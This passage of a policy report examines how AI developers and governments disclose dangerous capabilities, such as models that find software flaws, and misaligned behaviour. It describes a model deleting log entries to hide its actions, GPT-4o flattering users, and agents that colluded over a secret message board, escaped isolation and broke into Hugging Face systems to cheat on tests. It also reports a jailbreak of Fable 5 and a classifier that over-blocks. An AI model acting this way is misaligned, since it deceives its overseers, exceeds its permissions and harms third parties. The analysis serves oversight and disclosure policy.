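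### Disclosure between developers

Anthropic had made a much shorter proposal in 2023. Its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for developers to tell each other about significant risks they discover and how to mitigate them, so that the others can test and protect their own models. Anthropic said it was piloting the process with other AI companies and would share what it learned with them and with governments.

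This could help with finding A if a rival was about to release a model with the same ability. It could also help with finding B, because another developer could run the same office tasks and look for missing log entries. But other developers cannot patch the programs that the model in finding A can attack. Anthropic's proposal also does not specify which risks count as significant or how soon a developer must share them. The later agreement between Frontier Model Forum members is similar and has the same limitation for finding A.

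### Seven questions a scheme has to answer

Without a software patch, the designers of a disclosure scheme have to separately answer several practical questions that a patch would settle almost automatically. The table compares ordinary practice with the 2024 proposal.

| Question | Software vulnerability | Dual-use capability |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report? | A way to violate a security policy | A capability above a threshold that experts still have to define |
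| Who receives it? | The vendor, sometimes through a coordinator | The developer and the coordinator, then the relevant defenders |
| What does it contain? | Steps to reproduce the bug | The model's identity, test results and mitigations, but no training methods |
| When is it due? | Usually when the finder chooses | Within a legal deadline for developers, which Congress would set |
| What can the recipient do? | Write a patch | Verify the finding, strengthen likely targets and seek limits on access |
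| What protects the finder? | The vendor's promise not to take legal action | Whistleblower protection and limits on how agencies use reports |
| When does the case close? | When a patch is out or a deadline has passed | The proposal sets no end point |

O'Brien and colleagues point to the deadlines for reporting cyber incidents. Federal agencies must report an incident within an hour of discovering it, and a 2022 law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours. But an incident is easier to date than a capability, because testers may need weeks to establish that a model can do something reliably. A deadline for reporting a capability would have to specify whether the time runs from the first success or from the confirmed result.

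The contents of a report also depend on who will read it. O'Brien and colleagues want reports to include the computing power used in training, which could help an agency judge who else might build a similar model. A software maintainer would find it more useful to know which kinds of flaw the model finds, how much each attempt costs and when the developer plans to release it. The coordinator could send different parts of the report to each group. O'Brien and colleagues would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques because competitors could steal them.

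Protection for finders should cover companies as well as individuals. To encourage voluntary reports, O'Brien and colleagues suggest contracts in which agencies promise to keep the information secure and use it only for agreed purposes. They would also exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who propose a similar central body for jailbreaks, want non-disclosure agreements to let researchers notify governments and every affected developer. They also warn that a developer may avoid recording a risk because the record could later help someone sue it for negligence. Protection from lawsuits would reduce this fear, but a blanket exemption could let a developer escape responsibility for a danger by reporting it.

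Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe developers can usually fix a jailbreak, so their proposed embargo can end once developers have had a reasonable time to do so. An embargo on disclosing a capability that has no fix needs a different end point.

### How long secrecy is useful

O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders have time to prepare only if attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. Secrecy helps keep attackers from learning about the capability, but it stops being useful once defenders are ready, the finding leaks, or attackers have a comparable model.

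Openly released models, whose safeguards are easy to remove, give a rough idea of how soon attackers might catch up. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured general ability with an index that combines many tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers hacking ability specifically. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate estimate for hacking ability from October.

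| Source of estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, tests of models released from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, the testers tried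 again a few times.

These figures leave little time for ordinary patching. Suppose testers discover finding A one month before the model's release, and an open model matches it four months after the release, giving defenders five months. If the coordinator and CISA take a month to verify the report, and maintainers then take the 90 days that Project Zero allows, users have only one month to install the patches. This schedule also assumes that maintainers learn of every important flaw at once, but finding the flaws takes time too.

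Attackers may not have to wait for an open model. If the developer releases its own model with weak safeguards, attackers can jailbreak it on the first day. They may also learn about the capability from the developer's advertising, so keeping the testers' report secret would achieve little. Postponing the release would give defenders more time to prepare than secrecy alone.

The lag could also be longer than these averages suggest. AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will match two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which showed some of the largest improvements in hacking ability it had seen. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, an open model that outperformed GLM-5.2, and found it still far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks. These estimates are of little use for judging the lag in biology, because capabilities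 there can depend on specialised data that open developers may not have.

A fixed deadline would therefore suit some findings badly. The coordinator could instead set a provisional date, perhaps four months after the model's release, and test each new open model. If one matched the reported capability before that date, the coordinator would publish immediately, because staying quiet would mainly leave other defenders unprepared. If open models remained well behind and defenders were making progress, the coordinator could wait longer. CERT/CC already moves publication dates for similar reasons.

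The coordinator could also publish in stages. It could first warn the public that models can now find a certain class of flaw, so that small companies can prepare too, and withhold working exploits until maintainers have patched the affected programs.

### Finding A in the proposed system

The team behind finding A would report the capability to the developer and the coordinator. It would also report each flaw to the maintainers of the affected program in the usual way. Maintainers can fix a flaw without knowing which model found it, so many people could start patching while only a few knew about the capability. However, a sudden increase in reports might make the maintainers suspect it.

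CISA could then arrange for the model to examine other widely used programs, as in the infrastructure case. This would turn one warning about a general ability into many reports of specific flaws, each of which somebody can fix. The volunteers who maintain free software might struggle to check all the reports and fix the flaws before attackers get a comparable model.

Many of those volunteers live outside the United States, but O'Brien and colleagues designed their system only for US companies and agencies. They suggest that the government could warn other countries, but they leave the procedure for future research.

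Programmers will also keep writing new flawed code, so finding A could never close the way a report about one bug does. The coordinator could end the special secrecy once comparable models are widely available. By then, software companies would have to include the capability in their normal security planning.

### Finding B in the proposed system

Finding B might not qualify for a report. The executive order's definition includes evading oversight through deception, and a model that deletes log entries does this. But the definition requires a serious risk to security or public safety, and the model was doing ordinary office work. The definition also concerns capabilities, and finding B is a tendency. O'Brien and colleagues say that tendencies may be worth sharing if they are worrying enough, for example a tendency to cause extreme harm. Deleting log entries in a few percent of office tasks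 would probably fall short of that.

Even if it accepted the report, the coordinator would have trouble deciding where to send it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that model autonomy and deception do not fit clearly within any existing agency's responsibilities. They tentatively assign deception to CISA, in a group that would also handle persuasion and political manipulation. The other proposed members include the Federal Election Commission and the FBI's task force on foreign influence. These bodies' knowledge of people who deceive the public may not extend to models that deceive their users.

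For autonomy, the proposed lead is a team inside the coordinator. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a model might escape human control, the developer may be the most important first responder, because it can contain the model or shut it down. Finding B could therefore return to the developer, which already had the testers' report.

The coordinator could still tell other developers, who could test their models for the same tendency. CAISI could check whether retraining had made the concealment rarer. But the model's customers are best placed to reduce the harm, because they can compare its summaries with what it did. They will do so only if they know about the finding, which favours early publication over an embargo.

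### Leaks, thresholds and too many reports

A central office with a file on every dangerous capability would be an obvious target for spies. The government has lost similar material before. Dark Reading (2017) reports that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked secret attack tools belonging to the National Security Agency (NSA). According to The Washington Times (2017), attackers later carried out large attacks in the United States and abroad with hacking tools that the government had lost control of.

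A capability report is less dangerous than an attack tool if it contains no exploits. Someone who stole the report on finding A would learn that the model could find flaws, but would still need the model to find them. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the coordinator collect only the information it needs to sort reports, and protect it with very strong security. However, their proposed working groups would make secrecy harder, because they list a dozen bodies for biological weapons alone and suggest that the coordinator could send reports to a whole group at once.

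Vague thresholds are a more immediate difficulty. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed independently said that existing definitions were too vague. One person might use "high" risk to mean about 10 expected deaths, and another 1,000 or more. A company worried about penalties would then report almost everything, while one worried about losing legal protection might report too little.

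O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting a method that CISA uses for software, which produces a decision such as "track" or "act" instead of a numerical score. For finding A, the decision might depend on how many systems are exposed and how much skill an attacker needs. This would make disagreements easier to see, but experts would still have to agree on where each category begins. Small improvements would also be a problem, because a model could change a lot over a year without any single version crossing a threshold.

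O'Brien and colleagues expect the coordinator to receive between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, mostly from 5 to 10 leading companies. If ten companies each tested their models four times a year and reported separately on six kinds of risk, they would send 240 reports a year. The proposed office would have 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million. At 1,000 reports, each person would handle about 67 a year, which seems manageable if most need only a quick check. Verifying a biological capability in a laboratory would take much longer, but the working groups would handle that testing.

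The estimate is less certain for reports from the public. O'Brien and colleagues expect many of these to be less reliable, and would prioritize reports from known evaluators and experts. This would speed up sorting, but an unknown researcher with an important finding might have to wait while defenders ran out of time.

### A government that wants the capability

The agencies that receive a warning may want to use the capability themselves. A model that finds flaws in American software can also find them in software that foreign governments use. An intelligence agency might prefer that maintainers not hear about some of those flaws.

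The US government already faces this conflict with ordinary vulnerabilities. When the NSA discovers a flaw that the vendor doesn't know about, it can tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Agencies decide together through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the Obama administration set up. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the first public version of the rules, favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the vulnerability.

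The process applies to newly discovered vulnerabilities in information systems, so it may not cover finding A itself, but it should cover the flaws an agency finds by running the model. An agency could warn infrastructure operators about the capability and still keep some of those flaws secret.

The short lag between closed and open models weakens the case for agencies keeping flaws secret. If one model can find a flaw, a comparable model may find it within months, and other countries could then use it against American systems. Keeping a flaw secret for a year would therefore be riskier than it was when finding one required rare human skill.

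O'Brien and colleagues do not discuss the equities process. They suggest the government could reassure other countries by credibly showing that it does not intend to turn a reported capability into a weapon. They also want the coordinator to be independent of any one party, and their proposed group for hacking does not include the NSA or the armed forces. But the most serious reports would go to the National Security Council, which has to consider intelligence and military interests as well as defence.

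The conflict would be reduced if flaws found using a reported model went by default to the maintainers of the affected software. The finder could also keep the right to publish after a deadline, as in ordinary vulnerability disclosure. Without that right, a scheme meant to give defenders time could let an agency delay warning them indefinitely.

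## Cases in which governments were told of a dangerous capability

When O'Brien and colleagues published their proposal in 2024, developers of major AI systems were legally required to give the US government the results of their safety tests. That requirement ended in January 2025, and since then developers' warnings to the federal government about dangerous capabilities have mostly been voluntary. Three models from 2026 show what happened when governments learned of a hacking ability that nobody could remove.

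### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. It required AI developers to share important information, including safety test results, with the Commerce Department. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the government would start applying the requirement in January 2024. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that officials wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public".

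Developers had to disclose their test results even if they did not find the results alarming, so officials did not have to rely on a company to decide what was dangerous. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology had not yet written a common standard for the tests, and a company whose tests missed a capability could obey the order without reporting the capability.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also made voluntary agreements in 2024 to let CAISI evaluate their models. Those agreements outlasted the order.

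### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could do almost exactly what finding A describes. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

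Anthropic reported these flaws to the maintainers in the usual way. For many of those still unpatched, it published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match what it had in April.

Anthropic said in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that it had also briefed senior US officials, including some at CISA and CAISI, on the capability itself before the announcement. Fortune (2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic had privately warned top officials about large-scale cyberattacks. The company offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer could not establish whether officials had accepted. Relations were poor at the time. The government had tried to declare Anthropic a supply-chain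 risk in a dispute over military and surveillance uses of its models, and a judge had blocked the move.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the simulated 32-step attack that AISI later used to test open models. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

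AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It could not say how the model would fare against well-defended systems, because the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, which focused on industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI as reporting in May that a newer version had finished the second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

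AISI's advice to organisations was to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs. These mitigations leave the model unchanged.

### Defenders first

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing it gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

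Anthropic thus did much of the work that O'Brien and colleagues had intended for a government coordinator. It chose which defenders to help, and it could include foreign ones, whom their proposal left for later. It also held a lot of dangerous information. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, observed that a private company now had powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project.

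A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

Repairs to open-source software went more slowly. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the table shows its progress on the flaws the model rated high or critical. Some of the reported flaws had not been checked first, because some maintainers asked to receive findings directly.

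| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found and rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. The number of patches was low partly because most reports were less than 90 days old, and Anthropic may have missed some silent fixes. But Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

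Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the project's public records after almost five months. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. At that point Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings. Its ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, but its dashboard counted 421 patches, so even with public records, outsiders had trouble establishing how much the project had repaired. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

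By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 percent. Many of the reports may have been recent, but nearly seven months had passed since the announcement. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the first could arrive in December, when most of the reported vulnerabilities might still be unpatched.

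### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government learned of Amazon's report. A call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and concerns about Chinese access to Mythos alarmed the administration, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

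On 12 June Anthropic received an export-control directive, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes to the Commerce Department. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic had to work out which report was probably behind the directive. Coordinated disclosure would have given it the evidence from the start.

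Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. It tried the same exploit task on eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. These accounts all come from one side of the dispute, Anthropic and critics of the directive.

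Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

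The classifier nearly fixed the bypass that Amazon had found, but it didn't change the model's hacking ability. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, which shares the underlying model, finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic also expects people to find more jailbreaks for Fable 5. Officials lifted the controls with the capability unchanged, so the classifier addressed most of their concern only if they were worried about the bypass rather than the capability itself.

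Moussouris said that no fix was possible without making the model less useful to defenders. For example, the new classifier blocks some harmless requests. According to Axios, security experts also worry that developers who fear punishment will remove abilities that defenders already use.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic pointed out that developers and governments had no common way to score the severity of a jailbreak. In July it published a draft scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from 0 (information only) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic adds up a jailbreak's scores on four questions to find its level.

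| Question | What gives a high score |
|---|---|
| How much capability does the attacker gain? | The jailbreak gives expert-level help that existing tools do not |
| How broad is the gain? | One technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| How easily can someone use it in an attack? | It takes little effort or skill with language models |
| How easily can someone obtain it? | The technique is public or very easy to find |

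If the attacker gains no capability, the jailbreak is at level 0 regardless of the other answers. Amazon's method would probably be at level 0 if Anthropic is right that eight other models could do the same thing. A government using the scale would then have had little reason to suspend the model. But the companies that wrote the draft sell AI models or access to them, so they have an interest in a scale that makes suspensions rare.

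Some of Anthropic's examples concern Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone discover it before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would be at level 0 because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic can also raise a level when a jailbreak exploits "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch", but this rule applies only after somebody has found a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want developers to extend the work to other severe risks. They also want independent experts to be able to hear appeals, because developers currently grade the jailbreaks of their own models.

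### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety framework has a level called Critical for the most dangerous capabilities. On 7 August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level for hacking, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026).

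OpenAI therefore warned the public 25 days before it settled the classification. If other developers did the same, defenders would have more time, at the risk of some false alarms.

Two days after the classification, OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, but the capability remains, as with Fable 5. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

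OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the US government for review. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Before release, the UK's AISI tested a version with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI's results became public in late September, but the American arrangements don't require anyone to publish what the reviewers found or whether they asked for changes.

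### The voluntary US review

The review that Astra went through grew out of the agreements with CAISI. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, some on unreleased models. But CAISI had no permanent basis in law, and Congress had not passed any of the proposals to provide one.

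The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government go further and require large developers to pass a security review to be eligible for government contracts, CNA reported that month.

President Trump chose a voluntary process instead. He had called off signing an earlier order because he did not want to slow innovation. Under the order he signed on 2 June, the government asks developers for access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which Axios expects to sort reports of jailbreaks and other threats to AI models. Anthropic promised to take part in it and to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. Axios questioned whether the administration still had enough cybersecurity talent after several departures and the sidelining of the country's main cyber agency.

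Thirty days may be enough to test a model, but it's too short for much patching. The maintainers who received Glasswing's reports had longer and still fell behind. The government could use the month to warn defenders, but the defenders would do most of their work after the release.

Early access doesn't guarantee that officials will be comfortable with a release. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government and AISI for weeks to test Fable 5's safeguards, and the directive still came three days after launch. A tester can always find a new bypass after release, so a pre-release review needs an agreed way to handle such findings.

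Semafor reports that officials finished the framework for the reviews by the start of August, but that the White House does not plan to publish it. Outsiders therefore do not know what standards the models have to meet. Semafor also cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the most advanced models from US developers. If so, they would exclude the open Chinese models that may eventually give many attackers these capabilities.

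Semafor's commentary partly defends the secrecy. It argues that officials have little to hide so far, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the review mainly gives the government early notice of new capabilities. Some of that knowledge could be valuable in offensive or defensive cyber operations, which governments usually keep private. That is a reason to withhold technical details, but it hardly explains withholding the criteria. It also suggests that the conflict over keeping vulnerabilities secret for spying could arise in these reviews.

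### A task force on notification

In October President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It will review how federal agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other system failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The group will also recommend better ways for the government to respond under its existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites The Wall Street Journal's account of the group's charter.

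The group has 120 days to report, which would be around the beginning of February 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton has already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and argued that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harms from AI. In late October the task force was still shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

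Most of the problems on the group's list are failures of some kind. A capability that testers discover in a model that works as designed might not count as a failure, and the group could improve the reporting of jailbreaks without creating a channel for reporting finding A.

### What the warnings achieved

The warning about Mythos Preview seems to have influenced policy. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that the model had led the administration to consider mandatory reviews, a month before it settled on voluntary ones. AISI's tests also gave British organisations a public, independent account of what the model could do.

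The patches came mainly from Anthropic's separate decision to give software makers and maintainers the model, or send them reports of particular flaws, so that they had something specific to repair. A briefing to officials could not have done this by itself. It might have led agencies to protect their own networks or alert power grid operators, but there is little public evidence of whether they did.

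The US government acted most forcefully against Fable 5, over a finding that appears to have been minor. In April, the government knew of a model with exceptional hacking skills, and Anthropic chose to restrict access to it. In June, the government shut down Fable 5, a public model, within days because of a narrow bypass. The intervention led to a better classifier and prompted developers to work on a common severity scale. It also cut off Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, though they could still use Anthropic's other models.

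### What outsiders cannot judge

The public cases may not be typical. All three involve hacking, and the developers announced the capabilities themselves. A company could have privately told the government about a dangerous biological capability. If it had, outsiders could not know whether officials had passed the warning to health agencies or done nothing.

Outsiders also cannot tell how often CAISI's testers find capabilities that the developers missed, or whether a developer has ever delayed a release because of such a finding. The public learned of CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, which had an interest in repeating it. Outsiders cannot check whether agencies that test these models report every software flaw they find to the maintainers.

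Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed report could contain working exploits. But AISI published Mythos Preview's success rates and the limits of its tests without giving attackers instructions. CAISI could publish the same kind of results, or at least a list of the models it has reviewed and the date it received each one.

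## Cases in which misaligned behaviour was found and disclosed

Developers can advertise a model's hacking ability because defenders want it, but they gain nothing similar by disclosing that a model acted against their wishes, as in finding B. OpenAI and Anthropic have still disclosed several such cases since 2025. In some, the model also exploited an ordinary security defect, which engineers could fix without changing what the model tended to do.

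### A model that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It disclosed the problem that week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and published the fuller account on 2 May.

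The case involved no attacker and no security defect. OpenAI believes that several changes to the training, which had each looked helpful alone, combined to cause the behaviour. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The new system prompt was a mitigation, and restoring the old version was close to a fix. The rollback worked much like a software update because OpenAI hosted the model and still had a version it considered more balanced. However, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so it had no standard measure of how sycophantic the old version was.

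Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the update. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

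The blogger Willison (2025), who had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of an outage. Engineers usually write a post-mortem after restoring the service, so they have no patch to wait for and little reason to embargo it.

### Two companies test each other's models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's publicly available models. They relaxed some safeguards for the tests and published their results on 27 August.

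Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users who wanted to do harm. All the models tested from both companies, except o3, showed some sycophancy. These included GPT-4o, months after OpenAI rolled back an update that had made it sycophantic, though Anthropic may not have tested the version used in ChatGPT.

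OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3. In a test for false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions.

These findings, like finding B, came from evaluations and concerned the models' dispositions. Nobody had suffered a loss, and neither company had a security defect to repair. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it had released earlier that month, did better on sycophancy and misuse. If a developer addresses a finding only in its next model, the old model will still have the tendency, which affects anyone who keeps using it.

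The exercise shows that developers can publish such findings about a competitor's models without waiting for a fix. Customers could use the results to choose a model or check its work more carefully. But the two companies had agreed to take part, and outside testers often lack that kind of cooperation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible, and told the public the next day.

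OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent account written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. About 5 percent used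 GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

The security defects included previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied the agents with software packages, and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. These defects made the break-in possible, but they do not explain why the agents attempted it. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the other agents cheat on the test.

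OpenAI handled the two parts differently in the weeks before the break-in. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the package service.

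OpenAI then followed the usual procedure for a software vulnerability. It blocked the affected parts of the service and, on 6 July, privately told JFrog, the service's maker, about the flaw. OpenAI restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. A day later, agents had reached the internet again, and they went on to exploit a separate flaw in the same service. OpenAI had blocked one vulnerability without changing the agents' tendency to look for others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

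Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's report has separate chapters on lessons for security and for alignment. For security, the company removed the package service from its test environment, restricted network access and strengthened the isolation of its agents. It also helped JFrog check the patches. These measures make another escape harder regardless of a model's disposition.

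To explain the disposition, OpenAI reviewed the model's training. It found that some tasks were impossible or broken, and that agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating on them or by probing systems outside the task. Both behaviours became more common during the training runs that led to the research model. The agents then faced more tasks of this kind in ExploitGym, whose 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from that group.

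By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, so the fix for that model was to withdraw it. OpenAI plans to penalise such behaviour more consistently when training future models and to test for it at more stages. It has not yet shown that these changes work, and the experiments on correcting misaligned behaviour give reasons to check them in unfamiliar settings.

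GPT-5.6 Sol remained available. OpenAI relies on the instructions and checks in its products to control the model's tendency to attack systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the products' instructions and software reduced the rate of such attacks by a model by a factor of more than 100. This is a strong mitigation, but it does not help when OpenAI runs the model without those measures, as it did in this test.

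OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work. The company says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A new procedure for misalignment will specify which behaviours staff must escalate and who may stop a test. OpenAI adopted it partly because such behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Staff had responded to the June alert as a security matter, and had no equivalent rule for when a model's conduct was reason enough to stop.

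### Agents that altered their own records

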